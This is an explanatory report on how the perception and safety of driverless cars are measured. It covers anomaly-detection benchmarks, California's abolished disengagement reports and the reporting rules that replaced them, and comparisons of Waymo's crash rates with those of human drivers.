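Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something felt wrong, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see. Driving between them would have snagged the leash. He didn't need experience of dogs on cables to avoid the accident. A driverless car that could detect oddness as reliably as he did would depend much less on having encountered each hazard before.

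The simplest method uses the classifier's confidence. For each pixel, the software takes the highest probability the network gives any known category and subtracts it from 1. The result should be high when no category fits well. But as an earlier section showed, softmax can give a category a high probability even when the object fits every category badly, so researchers have added other methods. Some train the network on road scenes with strange objects pasted in. Others measure how far an object's features lie from those of all the known categories.

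Researchers usually report two measures. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, averaged over all detection rates, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, so a lower FPR95 is better.

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its method with earlier ones on several sets of camera images, and *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) does the same for lidar points. The table shows the best figure in each comparison and the method that achieved it.

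| Benchmark | Best average precision | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies (camera) | 96.59%, LARAD | 1.98%, UNO |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles (camera) | 95.29%, MultiShiftSeg | 0.05%, OoDDINO |
| RoadAnomaly (camera) | 96.39%, PixOOD | 3.96%, LARAD |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (camera) | 93.55%, PixOOD | 0.54%, PixOOD |
| Spotting the Unexpected (lidar) | 35.67%, ReinSeg | 10.61%, ReinSeg |

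Camera methods have improved quickly. On the first benchmark, a leading method from 2022 had an average precision of 49.1%. But no method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD leads on two of them, but its average precision is only 68.88% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies, where it wrongly flags more than half of the normal pixels when set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels. A carmaker that chooses a method by its results on one set of images could find that it performs much worse on another.

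The lidar figures look much worse, partly because only about one lidar point in 2,200 belongs to an anomaly, which lowers average precision. When it detects 95% of anomalous points, ReinSeg also wrongly flags 20.55 million normal points across 1,960 scans. That is about 10,500 false points per scan, compared with about 40 correctly flagged. A car could not brake for every flagged point, but it could discard many of the false ones by grouping neighbouring points and checking whether they persist.

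Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are a promising addition because their training data includes far more kinds of objects than any driving dataset. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), adding such features to an existing detector raised its average precision on Lost & Found from 46.0% to 69.5%, but its FPR95 worsened from 4.4% to 8.4%. The detector's most confident alarms became more trustworthy, but catching the hardest anomalous pixels, which may be the ones that matter, produced more false alarms.

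Mu and colleagues also argue that detectors have learned to respond to strange textures. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin looks familiar, so a detector may fail to flag it even in the middle of a lane. To correct this, the researchers made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary background objects onto the road. This seems sensible, but whether a cone is out of place depends on the scene, since a row of them may mark roadworks.

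The image sets are also small. RoadAnomaly has 60 images and SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track has 110, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025). Sixty images of tyres, stones, animals and odd vehicles can't represent thousands of rare hazards. Scoring by pixel also gives large objects more weight, as it did for occupancy. Because researchers picked the images for their oddities, the scores don't measure how many false alarms a car would have in a month of ordinary driving, and that number determines how sensitive its detector can be.

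### Driving through rare scenes

Detecting something unusual is useful only if the car then responds sensibly. *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents a Waymo benchmark for testing this, with 4,021 recorded segments, totaling about 12 hours, of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of driving. A system receives the camera images and has to plan a path.

Human raters scored several possible paths for each scene. As *dVLM-AD* (2025) explains, a planned path that stays close enough to one of these gets that path's score, and beyond that the score falls with distance. This is fairer than comparing the plan with what the original driver did, because there may be several good ways round a fallen tree. The final score, out of 10, is the average over eleven categories of scene.

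*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published results on the hidden test scenes, including 7.84 for SimWAM and 7.856 for FROST-Drive. A vision-language model in *dVLM-AD* had scored 7.429. Some of these systems use language as well as vision, so they can reason in words about a scene before choosing a path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that such systems' results on this benchmark varied more than those of systems without language. The published scores don't yet show a clear advantage for reasoning in words, though it might well help with the worker and the stop sign.

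An average score out of 10 is also a strange measure of safety. A planner that scores 8 in 99 scenes and 4 in the hundredth averages 7.96, which is higher than the average of a planner that scores 7.9 in every scene, even if the first planner got the 4 for hitting somebody.

The test is also "open-loop", meaning that the car never drives the path it has planned. Other road users therefore don't react to it, and a small error can't grow into a large one over the next few seconds. The systems work from cameras alone, so their scores are weak evidence of how a car with lidar and radar would perform. Waymo could select only situations that it had recorded and recognised as rare, so hazards that its cars passed without anyone noticing are missing from both the benchmark and the learning loop.

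### Why a new city or road brings new hazards

A Good–Turing estimate applies only to the kind of driving that produced the log. Suppose a fleet has driven in one city until only 2% of its events are of a new kind, and then moves to a second city where 20% of events are of kinds found only there. At first, the share of new events will be that 20% plus 2% of the remaining 80%, or about 22%. Li and colleagues extend their method to allow for a change in the mix of cases, but only if the tester knows how the mix has changed, and a company entering a new city mostly doesn't.

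Some hazards come from local customs. Koopman's examples include chairs left in the street to reserve a parking space, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes. Climate creates others, even when the weather isn't extreme. A system trained on dry and wet roads may have no good response to a damp one, and may treat it as either dry or wet.

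In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed similar situations and recalled about 3,800 cars, which could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits. The software's general ability to detect obstacles was of limited use, since floodwater has a smooth surface and may look like wet tarmac. The danger depends on the water's depth, which neither a camera nor a lidar can easily measure from a distance.

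A new type of road can have the same effect within a familiar city. Waymo extended its freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Six cases were in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs. In the other seven, around San Francisco, they drove between cones that closed off a lane.

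Waymo's cars had driven past cones and closure signs on city streets for years. But on a freeway, the signs stand beside long ramps, the cones taper across a lane over hundreds of feet, and the car has far less time to interpret them. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached the lights and construction signs.

Much of what a fleet learns in one city carries over to the next, because pedestrians, lorries and traffic lights are much the same everywhere. A company should therefore learn less that is new from its tenth city than it did from its second. But expansion also means more miles, so a hazard that one small fleet would have met once in a decade may now turn up every few months. Even in a familiar city, new hazards appear, such as new designs of scooter or temporary road sign. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of meeting something unseen can only fall as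 testing goes on, but their proof assumes that the world doesn't change in this way.

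## What did disengagement reports show, and why did California drop them?

A company needs a full log of its software's failures to estimate how many hazards the software has yet to encounter, and outsiders don't see that log. From 2014, the closest public substitute was a yearly report that California required from every company testing automated cars on its roads. It listed disengagements, the times during a test when the safety driver or the system switched off automated driving. California abolished the reports in April 2026. Readers could use them to tell a mature system from a very immature one, but not to tell reliably whether a mature system was still improving.

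### What companies had to count

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits, defined disengagements in a section of the California Code of Regulations titled *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. In a test car with a safety driver, a disengagement occurred when automated driving switched off because the technology had detected a failure, or when the driver had to take "immediate manual control" to keep the car safe. In a test car with nobody at the wheel, it was any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

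Each report covered December through November. For every disengagement, the company stated who or what initiated it, the type of road, and the cause in plain language. It also listed how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement. In the last full year, for example, Waymo reported 3,346,709 miles and 174 disengagements, or 19,234 miles per disengagement.

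| Company | Miles per disengagement in earlier reports | Year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,240 (2015), 5,128 (2016), 29,945 (2020) | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 7,756 (2021) | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2,022 (2019), 2,044 (2024) | 646 |

The 2025 figures, and Nuro's for 2024, come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes Uber's attempt to limit its legal liability, and Nuro supplies the technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, but the ratios follow from the counts the group took from the DMV's data. The three companies' miles total 4.7 million, about half of the more than 9 million test miles announced in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Most of the rest are probably the 4.192 million driven with nobody at the wheel.

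Waymo's first figure is an estimate. Business Insider's *The most common reasons real drivers seize control of a Google self-driving* (2016) reports that Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, had 341 disengagements in its first reporting period, and compares these with 1.3 million miles. But Waymo told the DMV a year later that it had driven 635,868 miles in California, 50% more than in the previous period, which puts the earlier total at about 424,000. The 124 disengagements for 2016 come from IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and the ratio for 2020 comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

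Waymo's ratio rose about 24-fold in five years and then fell by a third. Zoox's rose nearly eightfold in four years. Nuro's was no better in 2024 than in 2019, and it then fell by two-thirds in a year. Hawkins reports in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that Nuro had 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles in 2019.

Zoox's figure in the last column is three times as good as Waymo's, but it is based on only 20 disengagements, so the underlying figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Chance doesn't explain the whole gap, but the companies may also have tested on different roads and given their safety drivers different instructions. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

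### How often was perception to blame?

Companies classified the causes of their disengagements themselves. Google attributed 119 of its first 341 disengagements (35%) to a "perception discrepancy", meaning the car had failed to identify an object correctly. In 2017, perception discrepancies accounted for 16 of Waymo's 63 disengagements (25%), according to The Robot Report. "Unwanted" manoeuvres accounted for 19, and wrong predictions of what other road users would do accounted for five.

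This is weak evidence that perception's share fell. With only 63 events, a 25% result is compatible with an underlying share of about 16% to 37%. The share is also a poor measure of progress, because it would stay the same if engineers halved every kind of failure.

The label "perception discrepancy" also covered both false alarms and missed hazards. Google's example was a car that mistook an overhanging branch for an obstacle, but a missed cyclist would have gone into the same category. A combined count can't show whether a detector has improved or just become less cautious.

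Other companies' labels were even harder to use. The law firm Fenwick found in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that "perception discrepancy" was the most common reason given but had no clear, fixed meaning. Valeo called a similar error a false detection. Toyota's research institute described nearly all its disengagements as proactive ones by the safety driver, which identifies who took over but not why. Pony AI did describe each event in detail, so the vagueness was avoidable.

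Even carefully labeled disengagement reports would have left out perception failures that neither the software nor the safety driver noticed, because neither had a reason to disengage.

### How the ratio can rise while the software stays the same

Suppose a company tests its cars for 100,000 miles a year. In the first year, it drives half of those miles downtown, with a disengagement every 1,000 miles, and half in the suburbs, with one every 5,000, for a total of 60 disengagements. The company then makes three changes, none of them to the software.

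| Change, added to those above it | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,667 |
| Only a tenth of the miles are downtown | 28 | 3,571 |
| Safety drivers wait longer before taking over | 18 | 5,556 |
| The company stops counting precautionary takeovers | 9 | 11,111 |

The number of miles per disengagement has risen nearly sevenfold in three steps. First, the cars drive easier routes. Second, the safety drivers wait longer before taking over, and in ten of the 28 cases the car resolves the problem itself, but the longer wait makes the testing more dangerous. Third, the company excludes half of the remaining takeovers, say those near roadworks, as sensible precautions that safety didn't strictly require.

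All three changes were possible under California's rule. Companies reported their own figures and chose their own roads, and easier roads produce fewer disengagements, as The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) points out. Waymo drove most of its 2016 miles in and around Mountain View, a suburban city. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* criticises the definition of a disengagement as vague enough for companies to leave out certain events.

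The ratio could also make a careful company look worse. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, Google's goal in testing was to learn about its software, so it had the car hand over control readily. This approach gives a company's engineers more failures to study, but it also worsens the company's ratio.

Google's first report included a more useful number, based on simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Google found that 13 of the disengagements, about 4%, would have ended in a crash, or one every 33,000 miles. The result depends on how realistically the simulator makes other road users behave, but it at least distinguishes takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were only precautions. If every company had run such simulations to a common standard, their drivers' caution would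 have affected the results much less.

### Why commercial miles never counted

California required companies to report disengagements under their testing permits. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides needs a deployment permit, which did not require these reports. This made some sense, because a driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over. But it meant that the reports no longer covered a service once it was ready for the public.

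The miles missing from the reports soon outnumbered those included. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies reported about 9.1 million test miles in the year to November 2023, the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4.5 million for the next year, and the final year added about 9 million. Even if Waymo had driven all those test miles, at least 37 million of its miles would have been outside the reports.

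This also distorted the ratio for the miles still reported. Suppose a company tests for 900,000 miles on streets its software knows well, with a disengagement every 50,000 miles, and for 100,000 miles on new roads, with one every 5,000. It averages about 26,300 miles per disengagement. Once the company starts commercial service on the familiar streets, only the new roads stay in the report, and the ratio drops to 5,000 even though the cars drive as before. A similar change may explain why Waymo's ratio was lower in 2025 than in 2020, though the published figures can't rule out other causes.

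*AB3061*, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended reporting to deployed cars. It would have required quarterly summaries of miles travelled and unplanned stops, and required the DMV to publish the reports.

### Why the DMV dropped the reports, and what they were still good for

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included disengagement reports. In its December 2025 *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV accepted comments asking it to replace them. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of how safely automated driving systems perform. Industry commenters had argued that many takeovers are routine or discretionary and don't indicate a system failure.

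That is a fair criticism of the reports as companies filed them. But elsewhere in the same document, the DMV says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's text actually covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety, so companies should never have reported a routine change of driver. If they were reporting such events, the DMV could have tightened the definition and checked the filings instead of abolishing the measure.

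The reports were useful. Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, though federal crash reporting has since provided another. Disengagement reports also produced evidence sooner than crash records could. A company may drive 150,000 miles without a serious crash, which proves very little, but Nuro's 244 disengagements over that distance show that its cars still needed frequent help.

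Very large differences between companies were informative even though companies defined disengagements inconsistently. In 2016, Waymo drove over 95% of the test miles in California but reported only 124 of the 2,578 disengagements. It averaged 5,128 miles per disengagement, while the other eight companies together averaged fewer than 14. Differences in routes and reporting habits could hardly have produced a gap that size. This information would have been useful to a regulator deciding whether a company was ready to remove its safety drivers.

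A high number of miles per disengagement was much weaker evidence that a car was safe. Cruise reached about 42,000 in 2021, according to *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, two years before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Safety drivers would almost never see software misjudge where a car has been hit, because their job is to prevent collisions.

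### What companies report now

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The table, based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), shows the four main reports and how often companies file them.

| Report | With a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that a person had to handle | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
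| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report one only if a person took over because of it. They give the time, location and cause, which can be a software or hardware problem, another road user, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, lost communication, another emergency or a collision.

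Hard braking means slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, or about 7 miles an hour. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, because the DMV considers unexpected braking more dangerous there. The report includes the kind of object that triggered the braking, its distance, and how fast the car was approaching it.

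A vehicle is immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane with nobody at the wheel, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the scene or remotely. The company reports how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV had until now learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

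Companies must also file collision reports in the federal format for all types of permit. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to a company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists new powers to restrict fleets.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The California DMV has posted blank templates for the reports on its *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* page, but the completed reports do not appear to have been published yet. The DMV's memo sets deadlines for companies to file the data but none for publishing it.

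### What the new data could reveal about perception

The hard-braking reports could be the most useful for studying perception, because distance and closing speed give a rough idea of how late the car responded. A car closing at 15 metres per second on a stopped vehicle 20 metres away would hit it in 1.3 seconds without braking, and must brake at 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time. Many such events involving large, stationary objects on open roads would suggest that cars were detecting them late. When a car brakes hard for pedestrians, it might be because they had just stepped out from behind something.

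False alarms will be harder to find because the company reports the object that the software recognised. If the software brakes for a plastic bag it has labelled as a pedestrian, the report will probably list a pedestrian. The DMV had planned to make companies explain fully what caused each braking event when they applied to change their driverless permits, but it dropped this after objections about the labour involved. A missed object doesn't trigger braking, so it can't appear in the reports. A fall in hard braking could therefore just reflect a higher detection threshold.

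The limits on where and when hard braking must be reported also exclude some of the most important cases. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica apparently braked hard enough to qualify, but it was in commercial service on a road with a 25-mile-an-hour limit. The new rules would have required a collision report but no braking report. If the car had stopped just in time, they still would not have required a braking report.

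System-failure reports have a more serious gap. Suppose the software runs normally but labels a pedestrian as a parked vehicle, and the safety driver brakes. Under the old rule, this was clearly a disengagement, because safety required the driver to brake. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a wrong label is a "malfunction or degradation", and it could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Uber's equipment reported no fault in the Tempe crash. The listed causes also don't include perception, so a perception failure that the company does report may appear only as a software issue unless the written description explains it.

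Immobilisation reports are a clear improvement because they cover the commercial service, and combined with the mileage reports they will show how often cars get stuck per mile. The required details don't include the cause, however. A car might stop because it can't identify an obstacle, because traffic lights have lost power, or because someone has put a cone on its bonnet, as activists did in 2023. If a remote worker gets the car moving with advice alone, the stop doesn't count. Cars that wrongly keep going, such as those that entered closed freeway lanes, aren't immobilised, so perception failures of that kind would appear only if they led to a collision or a police notice.

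No one will be able to link the new figures to the old ones, either. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025 and the new monthly reports began in August 2026, so there is no period for which a company's disengagements can be compared with its system failures.

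## What do crash reports and crash rates show about progress?

Crash records cover the commercial miles that California's disengagement reports left out. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under its Standing General Order. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its cars crash. They crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, and their rate of crashes that set off an airbag appears to have fallen. These rates are good evidence about safety, but only indirect evidence about how often the software misses or misidentifies something.

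### What companies must report to NHTSA

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software switched off just before impact. A car counts as involved if it allegedly contributed to a crash between two other vehicles, even if it touched neither. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

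Earlier versions of the reporting rules covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites reports of one car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot and of a parking gate's arm coming down on another. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

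The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and removed some of the most trivial cases. These are the rules for automated driving systems:

| Result of the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
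| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | None |

The June 2025 cut in crash reporting requirements makes sense for studying perception. Operators must still report a robotaxi that bumps into a bollard, but they may not have to report one that another driver bumps at a red light. But the cut also lowers the number of reports without any improvement in the software, so totals from before and after it aren't comparable.

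The public data have other limits. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. They can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. One crash can also produce several records. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found only 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and Cruise had each reported the same Cruise crashes. Under the amended order, usually only one company has to report each crash.

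NHTSA's summary of the data fields lists the road, the object struck and the narrative, but not the cause. Outsiders who want to know whether the car failed to detect something therefore depend on a narrative that the company wrote and may have partly withheld. Waymo's narrative of the Austin crash described earlier probably left out the main cause.

### Turning a count into a rate

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 797 federally reported crashes in six months. We can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how far the cars drove. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. If the miles quadrupled over the same period, the crash rate would have fallen by a quarter.

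The human crash rate must also use the same unit as the robotaxi rate. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, according to figures that Waymo cites. Vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts only its own vehicles and miles, so a collision with a private car adds one crashed vehicle, and the fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make an average fleet look 75% worse than average.

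Then there is chance. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the number in *m* miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*m*. After *n* crashes, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs between

$$\lambda_{\text{low}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2n}}{2m} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{\text{high}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2n+2}}{2m}$$

where χ² stands for the given percentile of the chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. At the lower limit, *n* or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, *n* or fewer would. Three crashes in 10 million miles give a rate of 0.3 per million, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.88. Three hundred crashes in a billion miles give the same rate, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.34.

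When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's smaller sample. The gap between its mileage and the trillions of miles that Americans drive, which critics often point out, therefore matters less than it seems to. A more serious worry is that crashes may not be independent. Errors can cluster, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, and this makes a Poisson interval too narrow because it assumes independence.

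### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first at 7.1 million driverless miles and later at 56.7 million. In the second paper, they separated crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

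Waymo updates the comparison on its website using much the same method. It counts its own crashes from the federal reports, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, about 32% of the total, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

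El Español reports that in the latest update, through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this at 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

The table shows these results alongside those of an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The intervals come from the Poisson formula. Waymo's crash counts are calculated from its published rates and reductions, so they may be off by one or two.

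| Crashes counted | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, to December 2024 (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.63) | 4.06 | 68% |
| Any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 182 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed, to March 2026 (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 66 | 0.30 (0.23–0.38) | 1.68 | 82% |
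| Serious or fatal injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

Chance can't explain any of these gaps. Even the serious-injury result, which is based on only about three crashes, is compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. The larger uncertainty is whether the human crash rates cover the same kind of driving.

### The insurers' study

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues handled the mismatch in reporting differently. They read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company's name on it. After removing duplicates, events that weren't really crashes, and crashes on private property or during manual driving, they judged 22% of the remaining 736 incidents definitely or possibly reportable.

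Waymo was involved in 89 of the crashes, Cruise in 50, Zoox in 10 and other companies in 10, according to Carrier Management (2026). Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and 64 of its 89 crashes happened with nobody at the wheel. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, the difference was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

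Crash rates varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo later reported 0.70 injury crashes per million miles there, over 15.8 million miles, against a benchmark of 3.35.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each decision, and all three knew they were reading about automated cars. The study also covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest update. As Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* correctly notes, the study supports Waymo's newer figures but doesn't verify them.

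### Are the benchmarks fair?

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. Critics cited by Infobae argue that doing better than this average mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce crashes by roughly 12%, far less than the 82% reduction for Waymo. The largest reductions are also at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles by June 2026 and human drivers would have had about 404.

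Researchers have used insurance claims to test the objection about old cars directly. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo employees among its authors, covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer property damage claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. In a follow-up over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

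The studies don't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. That comparison would need the number of miles such people drive, which nobody records. Waymo defends the average driver as the right benchmark because that comparison shows how its service changes the present level of harm. This is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

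The choice of roads is harder to settle. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. The city's average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead face a benchmark of

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$$

so a fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles is 50% better than the city average but 75% better than human drivers on its own mix of streets. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment, and the IIHS study did not. That may help explain why the IIHS found a gap of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes, although the two results also count different crashes. San Francisco's urban area includes a lot of suburb, so an unadjusted average probably treats Waymo too harshly there. But the adjusted figure is only as good as the data on where people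 drive and crash.

Waymo hasn't been able to adjust its results for the time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. Its cities get almost no snow, so the results can't be extended to a Minnesota winter. Analysts also object that its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results exclude freeways, where California has banned Waymo.

The correction for unreported injuries has a modest effect. If Waymo had assumed that people report every injury crash, its benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no such correction.

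Robotaxis often travel empty, so they may have fewer injury crashes partly because there are fewer people inside to hurt. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

Finally, Waymo calculates these results itself. It publishes the list of crashes it used, so others can check it against the federal reports, but both Waymo and the IIHS rely on Waymo's count of its own miles. Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to erase the difference in injury crashes, which is hard to believe, particularly now that California requires quarterly mileage reports. Koopman makes a better criticism, reported by Infobae, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and smaller incidents. The crash rates do leave out a lot, though that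 doesn't make them wrong.

### Is Waymo's crash rate falling?

The Los Angeles Times wrote in November 2026 that its analysis of federal data showed that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The article gives no figures or dates. Changes in the reporting rules could have caused some of the drop if the newspaper counted every reported crash.

Airbag crashes are a better test, because companies had to report them both before and after the amendment. A worked example on Waymo's site gives an earlier total of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. By March 2026 the total was about 66 in 220.6 million miles, which means about 32 happened in the later 149.5 million.

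| | First 71.1 million miles | Next 149.5 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any airbag deployed | 34 | 32 |
| Rate per million miles (95% interval) | 0.48 (0.33–0.67) | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 1.65 | 1.70 |

Waymo's rate more than halved while the benchmark hardly moved, so easier streets don't seem to explain the change. The two intervals also don't overlap. The main reservation is that Waymo sometimes revises its method. For example, it now leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, and if the earlier total included any of those, some of the fall comes from the change in counting. This is still the best public evidence that Waymo's driving has become safer as the fleet has grown.

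The same subtraction shows how a falling rate can mislead. Waymo's cumulative injury crash rate fell from 0.71 per million miles in the March update to 0.67 in the June one, which implies a rate of only about 0.51, or 26 crashes, over the 50.7 million new miles. But the human benchmark also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, which implies a benchmark of about 3.2 for the new miles. Waymo's cars had apparently been driving more in places where people crash less. That shift alone would have reduced the expected number of crashes to about 29, and the difference between 29 and 26 could easily be chance.

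### How many miles does it take to measure deaths?

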